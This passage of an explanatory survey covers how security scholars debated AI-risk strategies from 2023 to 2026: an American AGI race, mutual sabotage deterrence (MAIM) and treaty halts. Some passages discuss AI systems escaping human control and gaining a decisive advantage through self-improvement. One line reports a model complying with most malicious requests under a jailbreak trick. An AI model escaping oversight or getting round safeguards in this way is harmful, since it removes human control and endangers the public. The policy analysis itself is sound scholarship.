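# How security scholars answered the AI risk community's grand strategies, 2023–2026

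## The two communities and the ideas they argue with

Between 2023 and 2026, two groups of writers argued over what governments should do as artificial intelligence (AI) comes to match or surpass human thinking. One group had spent years forecasting AI and worrying about the catastrophes it could cause, and some of its members went on to propose national strategies. These included a state-led American race to build such AI before China does, a balance in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and a worldwide halt enforced by treaty. The other group studies war, deterrence and great-power politics. Its members recognised much of the vocabulary in those strategies as their own because it came from the nuclear age. They responded at first mostly with objections and later with strategies of their own, and some of the proposers then replied.

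### Who belongs where

"AI risk community" is a loose term for researchers, advocates and donors whose work focuses on the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some are employed by AI companies. Most have backgrounds in computer science, mathematics or philosophy, and few have trained in the study of war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known case for an American race, had worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems under control. Dan Hendrycks, the sabotage proposal's lead author, is a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of a halt, is self-taught and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

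Security scholars, or strategists, are academics and think-tank analysts trained in international relations, deterrence or military affairs. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, is known for a 1995 theory of why rational states fight wars when a bargain would leave both better off. Scholars like him know a good deal about how states behave under threat, but few claim to know where AI is going. Fearon's paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of five papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), discusses a list of five security problems that advanced AI might pose. He admits that he has no "considered views" on the one that many in the AI risk community would put first, AI systems that become agents in their own right and threaten everyone.

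The two communities overlap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the sabotage proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and of the three only Hendrycks runs an AI risk organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who had already written about AI and deterrence with Henry Kissinger, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. They wanted to reach both audiences. Hendrycks discussed the paper with Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast from the national-security law site Lawfare. LessWrong, the AI risk community's own forum, carried a presentation of the paper titled *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*.

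Some strategists have also taken up the AI risk community's ideas. RAND, the American research organisation where much of nuclear strategy took shape, began an initiative on the geopolitics of AI in December 2023. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that it brings together technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers, and treats human-level AI as a "technically credible possibility", a premise many strategists elsewhere would not accept. The work is now based permanently at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, whose staff have run hundreds of simulations of AI-driven crises for officials and executives. Some of the money comes from donors prominent in the AI risk community, including Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. RAND says that donors have no influence on findings, and there is some support for this in the initiative's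 decision to commission Fearon's paper, which is among the most sceptical in print of the case for racing.

Members of each community also disagree among themselves. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, both from the AI risk side, published the essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" in April 2025, and David Abecassis of Yudkowsky's institute listed what MAIM would need to change before it could deter anyone. Among the strategists, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and transparent race could make the world safer, because states misjudge each other during the long, uncertain period before the technology arrives. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall and the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung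 draw on both communities' concerns to argue against a race, warning of defeat, war and losing control of the machines.

### The exchange in order

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Yudkowsky for an indefinite worldwide halt.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner's essay series "Situational Awareness" urged the United States to reach superintelligence ahead of China.
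- November 2024: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI.
- March 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM.
- 13 March 2025: Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, gave the first RAND reply, within days.
- July 2025: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, made the case for cooperation over racing.
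- September 2025: RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published the volume with Fearon, Kreps and Brundage.
- 22 September 2025: Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered MAIM's critics.
- Early 2026: Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offered restraint and resilience in place of threats.
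- March 2026: Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, tried to turn a polarised argument towards concrete plans.
- April 2026: Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed preparing to withstand the transition, whoever leads it.
- October 2026: Rendall and colleagues restated the case against racing for readers in international relations.

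### The forecasters' terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable human. A chess program can only play chess, but an AGI could also draft a contract, find the fault in a program and plan a supply route. Authors define the term differently. Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans as the standard, whereas Fearon deliberately includes everything from present-day language models to machines far more capable than humans, so that the argument will hold however capable AI becomes. The RAND volume's editors did not ask for a common definition, and its contributors do not share one.

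Predicted dates vary even more. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps, in the same volume, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have moved earlier quickly since then, and a few writers hold that AGI is already here. Some apparent disagreements about strategy are really disagreements about timing, because a government with one year to prepare has fewer options than one with thirty.

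Superintelligence, which some sources abbreviate as ASI, is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might, for example, design in a week a weapon that would take a national laboratory a decade. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that is by hypothesis inconceivable, and calls the standard wording "more of a placeholder than a definition". Fearon suggests asking instead what such a machine could *not* do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right about that, but their reply gives a defence planner nothing to plan against, and the debate between the two communities keeps stalling at roughly this point.

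The usual account of how AI might go far beyond human level is intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues ask readers to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. Even if bottlenecks held the overall gain to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The feared result is an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of systems shortens the wait for the next. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this in how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

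Forecasters disagree about how far this goes. The scenario "AI 2027" predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. "AI as Normal Technology", a rival essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual, year-on-year improvement like that of earlier innovations. The two teams explain their positions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Sceptics add that procurement, production and habit slow even brilliant ideas. That objection is stronger against claims about armies and economies than against claims about software, where a new version can replace the old one overnight.

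Recursion matters to strategists because it might widen one country's lead over another. Suppose a country is a year ahead of its rival when its research speeds up tenfold. By the time the rival reaches that same point a year later, the leader has made ten years of progress at the old pace. A lead large enough for one actor to dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, and shoot down whatever survived, would give its owner such an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the same condition a strategic monopoly and compare it with the conquistadors' power over the Aztecs. Whether any lead in AI could become that large is an open question.

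### The strategists' terms

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Deterrence by denial persuades the adversary that it is unlikely to succeed. For example, a country might spread its AI computing over many hardened sites so that sabotage would achieve little. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, so the same country might leave its data centres exposed but promise to hit back hard at anyone who attacked them. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller applies both to the protection of AGI projects and adds reassurance, such as sharing technology or making programmes more transparent, which makes leaving a rival alone more attractive. A serious weakness of punishment in the case of AI is that the victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or a quiet assassination.

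MAIM does not fit neatly under either denial or punishment. It is meant to deter a state from *building* something by threatening to break it before it is finished, which resembles denial. But the means range from corrupting a training run to physically destroying the facilities, and the violent ones start to look like punishment, with its risks of war.

A preventive attack is a strike made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack. Strategists distinguish prevention from pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Writers on AI use the two terms loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja write of states that "preemptively sabotage" a rival's projects, while Mazarr describes the same scheme as a threat of preventive war. By the usual definitions,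 Mazarr's term is more accurate, at least when the rival is still training its system and is not about to attack. The choice of term matters because governments have generally found pre-emption far easier to justify.

A secure second strike is a nuclear force that can retaliate even after a surprise attack. For example, an attacker could destroy every airfield and silo on land and still lose its cities to missiles from a submarine it could not find. When both sides have such forces, neither gains by striking first. Mazarr's main objection to MAIM starts from this point. Mazarr argues that the Cold War peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other, whereas MAIM would have each side stand permanently ready to strike. Much of the military fear of superintelligence is that it could eliminate the second strike.

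In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, they respond in kind, and everyone ends up worse off. If the United States put its largest data centre underground to protect it from sabotage, for example, officials in Beijing could reasonably read this as preparation for a secret dash to superintelligence. Kreps thinks AI makes the problem worse than nuclear weapons did, because missiles can be counted from above, while progress in AI is contained in code, data and private computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was winning.

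These arguments draw on realism, the school of international relations which holds that states have no authority above them and so must look after their own power and survival. A realist in Washington would disregard a Chinese promise never to misuse superintelligence and ask what China could do with it. Defensive realists think that states mostly want enough power to be safe, while offensive realists think that states want as much as they can get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum class MAIM as defensive realism because it assumes that survival is what motivates governments. Many AI risk researchers hold that an advanced AI would seek power whatever its final goals, since power helps with nearly all of them. Rendall and colleagues point out how closely this resembles what neorealists have long argued about states.

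### Where the positions part

Four questions divide the positions. One is whether a lead in AI turns into national power. Those who want a race tend to assume that whoever builds AGI first wins. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* instead describes an "AI diffusion marathon", in which the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy comes out ahead, regardless of which laboratory had the best model. The usual comparison is electricity, a general-purpose technology whose benefits came from wiring factories and homes.

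Even scholars who agree that a lead in AI confers power could disagree about how long it would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one camp that expects rivals to invest, imitate and catch up, and another that thinks AGI may let the leader entrench itself permanently. An essay in Lawfare takes the first view, arguing that weapons spread quickly even before the digital era and that software will spread faster because it is easier to copy. The second camp's view relies on AGI being able to improve itself, and nobody in this dispute can point to a past technology that could.

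Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Rehman and colleagues about whether threats keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will threaten dangerous projects anyway, and that it is sensible to make those threats orderly. Rehman and colleagues predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for a moment of danger that nobody can define.

The third question is whether rivals can agree to stop. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly, because the same systems often have both civilian and military uses, and inspectors would have to see a state's military and commercial secrets to tell those uses apart. Brundage is more hopeful about arms control for the most powerful models. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain and can perform only so many calculations a second, so inspectors might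 in principle account for most of what a country's computers have been doing. The case for a halt depends much more on this question than on the first two, because it hardly matters which country was ahead if an AI escapes human control.

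## The case for racing through a national AGI project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) runs to more than 160 pages. Its argument begins with graphs of computing power and ends with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site under government direction. Each step relies on the one before it, and he supports some much better than others.

### From trend lines to a secure site

Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By his figures, the computing power used to train the leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms, which get more out of each calculation, added about as much again. He calls the two combined "effective compute". It grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he compares the models' progress over that period to going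 from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold increase, by the end of 2027, and so another jump in ability of the same size.

He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, time to think and the ability to work through long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that one GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of tasks before such improvements and nearly 40% after them. From all this he concludes that models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

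In Lawfare two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected that this timeline rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Some of them can be seen in the essay itself. Two trends that each add half an order of magnitude a year give four orders in four years, so the best guess of five requires spending to grow faster than the trend. The comparison with schoolchildren is an impression rather than a measurement. Aschenbrenner also concedes that laboratories were running out of internet text to train on, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out". He answers that sceptics had been predicting such limits for a decade and that companies would spend billions to overcome this one. He also argues that spending cannot keep growing so fast after about 2030, so if AGI has not arrived by then, it may be a long way off.

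The next step is intelligence recursion. Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 companies would own tens of millions of advanced chips, enough to generate about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, those chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Keeping half of them for experiments would leave 100 million artificial researchers, soon working much faster than humans. Because experiments need chips and chips would stay scarce, he assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster, which would fit a decade of algorithmic advances into a year.

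He calls the tenfold figure conservative, but it is a guess, and most of the urgency depends on it. If research only doubled its pace, a one-year lead would equal two years of progress rather than ten.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on China, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead could do militarily. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that if superintelligence compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear-armed rival.

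But the coalition had spent those decades manufacturing its weapons and training with them. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build the factories, though he concedes elsewhere that robotics might delay this by a few years. His suggestion that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends mainly on what AI could do immediately, especially through hacking.

A lead would also give the United States time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but with a two-month lead it could not stop at all. One sceptical reply, *The AI guys meet national security*, summarises his attitude to AI that might doom everyone as "we can probably handle that". This is a little unfair, because the essay calls the control of superhuman AI an unsolved problem and says failure could be catastrophic,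 though its main remedy is a longer lead.

Aschenbrenner thinks China could erase that lead. In a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the entire United States has, and it could steal the technology it failed to develop itself. *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on espionage, argues for protecting both model weights and algorithmic secrets. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, so anyone who steals the file has the model. Algorithmic secrets are the research ideas that make training work, and a researcher could pass on some of them in an hour's conversation. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made that its top priority. The expert thought only something close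 to a government project would cut the chance to below 10%. The state can vet staff, imprison leakers, guard buildings and call on the National Security Agency.

*The Project*, the essay's chapter on organisation, predicts a national AGI project in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than a military takeover of the laboratories. The companies would join more or less voluntarily, and Congress would fund it. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would pool their resources with America's, while other countries would receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

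He also thinks it reckless to leave such a weapon with a company's chief executive. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

The argument about spies is more persuasive than the argument about war, but it does not justify a merger by itself. A government could guard data centres and vet researchers while competing companies kept building their own models. To justify a single project, he also needs his claim about command, that private firms cannot be trusted with such power, and his claim about safety, that they would race one another through the dangerous period unless somebody could order them all to slow down.

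### The Commission's version

Five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar idea the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes its call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition goes well beyond the usual one and comes close to superintelligence. The Commission favoured partnership with private companies and wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority, but it proposed no specific investment plan.

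The commission offered little evidence that there was a race. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its finding that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by emerging technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal by arguing that, historically, countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. Neither point shows that China had an AGI project to race against. If it had none, an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI might persuade it to start one.

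### Holding a lead without a state project

In May 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and one of the companies that such a project would absorb, made its own case for staying ahead of China. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible versions of that year, by which the company expects transformative AI. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has made up the difference by spreading them faster through its economy and army and selling them cheaply abroad.

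The paper argues that dictatorships have always needed people to watch and arrest others, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also warns that a close race would push firms on both sides to release models before testing them properly. There is some support for this concern in China, where only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In US government tests, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

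Anthropic thinks the lead in AI depends on chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It says Chinese laboratories keep up by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and "distillation", which means collecting an American model's answers in bulk through fraudulent accounts and training a cheaper model on them. It recommends tighter export controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It does not propose a state laboratory, and it rejects the idea that the race has a finish line after which one side has won for good.

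This programme is more modest than Aschenbrenner's and much easier to carry out. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both hope that a long lead will leave room for caution, but American laboratories compete with one another as well as with China, and a firm with an American rival gains no time for caution when China is two years behind. Aschenbrenner wanted a merger partly so that somebody could decide to use the lead for safety. Anthropic explains how to get a lead but does not say who would slow down once America had it. The company also has a commercial interest in policies that would weaken its Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, likened its confidence to religious dogma in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI.

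### What the Manhattan Project analogy gets wrong

The atomic bomb began as a government project because nobody else had a reason to build one, whereas advanced AI began in private companies, which already have the researchers, data centres, customers and money. The US government would be joining an effort several times the size of the Manhattan Project it was supposed to imitate. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at their peaks cost the equivalent of about $100 billion a year today. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and forecasts for 2026 ran from $600 billion to $700 billion.

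Aschenbrenner can reply that he wants the state involved more for its security and chain of command than for its money, and that his joint venture would leave the companies in place. He notes that the private sector would have a far larger role in it than in any nuclear weapons programme so far. This is a fair answer, but it makes Boeing, which the Pentagon does not run, the better comparison.

A second difference is that AI is sold while it is still being developed. Aschenbrenner points out that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and that Boeing built its 707 airliner with what it had learned from making bombers. In those cases, however, the military version came first and the government paid for it. AI sales help to pay for the next data centre, and Aschenbrenner's own investment forecasts rely on fast-growing revenue from office workers. A project that withheld the best models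 from sale would lose that income, and Congress would have to replace it. If the project kept selling access, customers could distil the models, however well the weights were guarded.

The third difference is that rivals can see the project. Germany never learned enough about the American bomb to try to stop it, but a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, and the essay made the plan public. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals would respond to an open bid for dominance with sabotage. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike "will be tremendous" and wants data centres protected against attack. He proposes that, once it was clear that America would win, it would promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on Chinese AI. But the most dangerous period comes before that point, while China might still use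 force to prevent an American win. China would also have to trust a promise that it would soon be unable to enforce.

Even people sympathetic to a national project doubt that it could be secure from the start. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China and other powers have probably penetrated the laboratories already, in which case merging them would bring the spies into the project. It also warns that Chinese-made components in the data centres could be used for spying or sabotage, and that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, but Aschenbrenner worries less about foreign supply. He compares foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits and says that what matters is keeping the data centres at home. The comparison is weak on this point because chips, unlike uranium ore, can contain hidden surveillance devices.

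### Prediction or advocacy

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that a government project is coming, and he says the open questions are when it will start and how good it will be. He compares this to the pandemic, when Washington ignored the danger for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars. Yet the pandemic is a poor precedent for merging the AI labs. The government paid for vaccines, guaranteed purchases and sped up approvals, but competing companies still made them. Officials frightened by AI could similarly impose security standards or award large contracts, and few of his arguments show that they would prefer a merger.

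Some researchers prepare for a national AGI project without endorsing one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government takes direct control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features to reduce its risks.

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman argues that the prediction itself is performative, meaning that it helps bring about the dangerous world it predicts. He draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why the great powers of the 20th century did so little to remove threats to all of humanity. Scholars of international relations say that leaders "securitise" an issue when they present it as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. Sears found that leaders could present the same danger as a threat to humanity, which calls for restraint by everyone, or as a threat to the nation, which calls for weapons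 and deterrence. Sears attributed the failures to the fact that the national version prevailed. In 1946, for example, American and Soviet diplomats discussed placing atomic energy under international control, but each government came to worry chiefly about what the other might do with the bomb, and the talks failed.

Aschenbrenner answers that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating. His plan includes cooperation only after America has won. Sears's history does not settle the matter, because mistrust between great powers could have caused both the national framing and the failure to cooperate. If so, gentler language would have changed little. Futerman has a stronger argument about the present case. In 2024 neither government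 had committed to a race for superintelligence, and a widely read essay announcing that one had begun could influence what both did next.

### The forecasts against events

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's dated forecasts as of 21 May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not come true or had been contradicted by events. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest data centres, support the finding about technology and infrastructure.

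| Forecast in *Situational Awareness* | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training cluster needs about 1 gigawatt of power | About 2026 | The largest AI data centre had 946 megawatts in June; Epoch AI projected 1,037 for another in October |
| AI investment worldwide reaches about $500 billion a year | About 2026 | Four American companies alone expected $600–700 billion of capital spending, some of it unrelated to AI |
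| A frightening demonstration, such as autonomous hacking | Before the project begins | In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software flaws by itself |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic reports that AI increasingly helps to train new models |
| Key AI secrets leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Hard to check from outside |
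| Laboratories merge, Congress votes trillions, democracies form a coalition | 2026 to 2028 | None had happened by May 2026, according to Dubach |
| Washington takes fright | 2026 or 2027 | President Trump announced a task force in October 2026 |

Aschenbrenner forecast electricity use and spending well. He extrapolated existing trends when many analysts, he complained, thought the boom was near its peak. His military argument remains untested because no country has had a superintelligence to use against another.

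Aschenbrenner relied on a frightening demonstration to convince officials to create the project. Mythos Preview was close to the demonstration he had described. According to Anthropic, it helped Firefox's makers fix more security flaws in April 2026 than in the whole of 2025. On 4 October, six months after its release, the Washington Examiner reported that President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. That is some evidence of the change of mood Aschenbrenner predicted. But a task force led by an intelligence chief is far less than a merged laboratory with trillions of dollars from Congress, and by Dubach's count Washington had loosened the export controls that Aschenbrenner wanted it to build on. He gave the project until 2028, so it could still appear.

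Aschenbrenner has acted on his forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund, and that several former OpenAI colleagues regarded him as a lucky novice who had turned hype into an investment pitch. Given the spending figures, that judgement seems harsh on his forecasts about the technology. But the figures also weaken part of his case for a state project, which was that the biggest data centres might need a national consortium. Private companies have built data centres of up to one gigawatt without one.

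## The case for deterring superintelligence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* partly in response to the race. Hendrycks said on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that the leading strategy until then had been an American Manhattan Project for AI, which depended on the United States getting well ahead of China and staying there. The Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, two months before the paper appeared, and Hendrycks no longer thought anyone could count on such a lead.

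The authors also reject two other courses. One is to lift all restraints on AI, which they think would give dangerous capabilities to anyone able to pay. The other is a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers pause once their systems show a hazardous ability, such as hacking. The authors say that armed forces want those abilities and that no government could be sure its rivals had stopped. They do not object to delay itself, but they think states will keep a promise to stop only if breaking it brings a forceful response.

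### The argument step by step

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether or not the rival can control it.
2. Large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect.
3. States that see the danger coming will therefore disrupt the projects that threaten them.
4. A state that expects this will not bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, because others would wreck the project before it was finished.

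The argument starts with a dilemma, set out in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence can use it against rivals if it keeps control, and endangers everyone, including its allies, if it loses control. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any one weapon than about how quickly the owner could invent and field new ones. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. The dilemma is well made because it does not require officials to believe that machines might escape human control. A general in Beijing who thinks that idea is science fiction still has reason to fear an American success, as long as the general believes superintelligence is possible.

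For the second step, the authors point to the size of the target. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and expanding it would be very hard if the next model needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, bribe or blackmail its staff, or cut off its supply of chips.

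The third step relies on the instinct for self-preservation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, asks American readers to imagine Beijing about to reach superintelligence first. Washington might reasonably threaten Chinese data centres with cyberattack, and Americans should expect the same from Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin if the positions were reversed. Putin has little chance of getting the technology first, so he would lose less from a general halt than Washington or Beijing would.

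The fourth step needs an assumption that the authors leave mostly unstated. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument with China as the saboteur and makes the assumption an explicit premise, that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If the United States instead rebuilt its data centres and retaliated, the sabotage would not have deterred it.

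### The ladder from spying to missiles

"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, a Cold War term for a series of steps from mild pressure to open war. The first step is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developers might blame bad luck. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

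The next step up is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

A state that escalates gradually gives its rival several chances to back down and shows each time that it is serious. The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and their case depends heavily on this. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable.

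### Why they chose intelligence recursion

A threat works better if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja single out intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research, as the trigger. They consider it the most likely way for a state to gain an unbeatable lead and also a plausible way to lose control of AI, so a single redline addresses both dangers.

Recursion is also supposed to be visible. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abecassis quotes a post in which Hendrycks says that a recursion would probably take months and would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Companies also openly say they want one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how AI that makes smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage.

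AGI would make a worse redline because it may not arrive on any particular day. Hendrycks expects AI to become brilliant at some things while remaining poor at others, and he would not be surprised if it published mathematics papers before robots could fold laundry. Some dangerous abilities also don't call for sabotage between great powers. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses, for example, would be most useful to terrorists, so Washington and Beijing would both want to keep it from them. Hendrycks thinks abilities that threaten a government's nuclear deterrent, such as finding submarines, are much more likely to provoke an attack.

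Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish "fully autonomous" recursion from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, but a company could move from assisted research to recursion by giving its systems a little more of the work each month. Several critics doubt that a foreign government could tell when the research had become fully autonomous.

### Keeping the standoff stable

The authors think mutual vulnerability has to be maintained. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles because a country that felt protected might be tempted to strike first. The authors want states to reach similar understandings about AI, agreeing not to bury or fortify their largest data centres. They think even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

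This puts them directly at odds with Aschenbrenner, who wanted to secure the laboratories against Chinese spies. When Frazier suggested on the podcast that the makers of the office chat program Slack should tighten their security, Hendrycks corrected him. He said that keeping a superpower out would take many years, drive away much of the workforce and make the standoff less stable, because each side would know less about the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors do want laboratories to keep out terrorists and criminals, so they are asking for security that stops those groups but lets in a foreign intelligence service. It is not obvious that companies could be that selective.

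States should also tell each other what they would do at each stage of the ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyber weapons would help them avoid using missiles. New data centres should be built in remote places, following the nuclear-age practice of aiming at military bases rather than cities. Hendrycks points out that an attack on a power plant would cause much more anger if the plant also supplied a city.

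States would also need to distinguish a dangerous AI project from a data center that only runs chatbots. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that they use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely only on spies. Its model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. Because human inspectors might learn trade secrets and remember them, the paper suggests using AI inspectors, an idea it calls speculative. These would read a project's code on site and report only whether it was complying. Later, states might install off-switches that several governments control jointly.

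With enough of these additions, MAIM starts to resemble an arms-control agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, compares a modified form of it to a global "Off Switch", in which countries watch each other closely and keep the means to stop dangerous work. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. On the podcast, Hendrycks said that states might eventually accept the building of superintelligence if several of them took part and the benefits were clearly shared.

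### Why not an American Manhattan Project?

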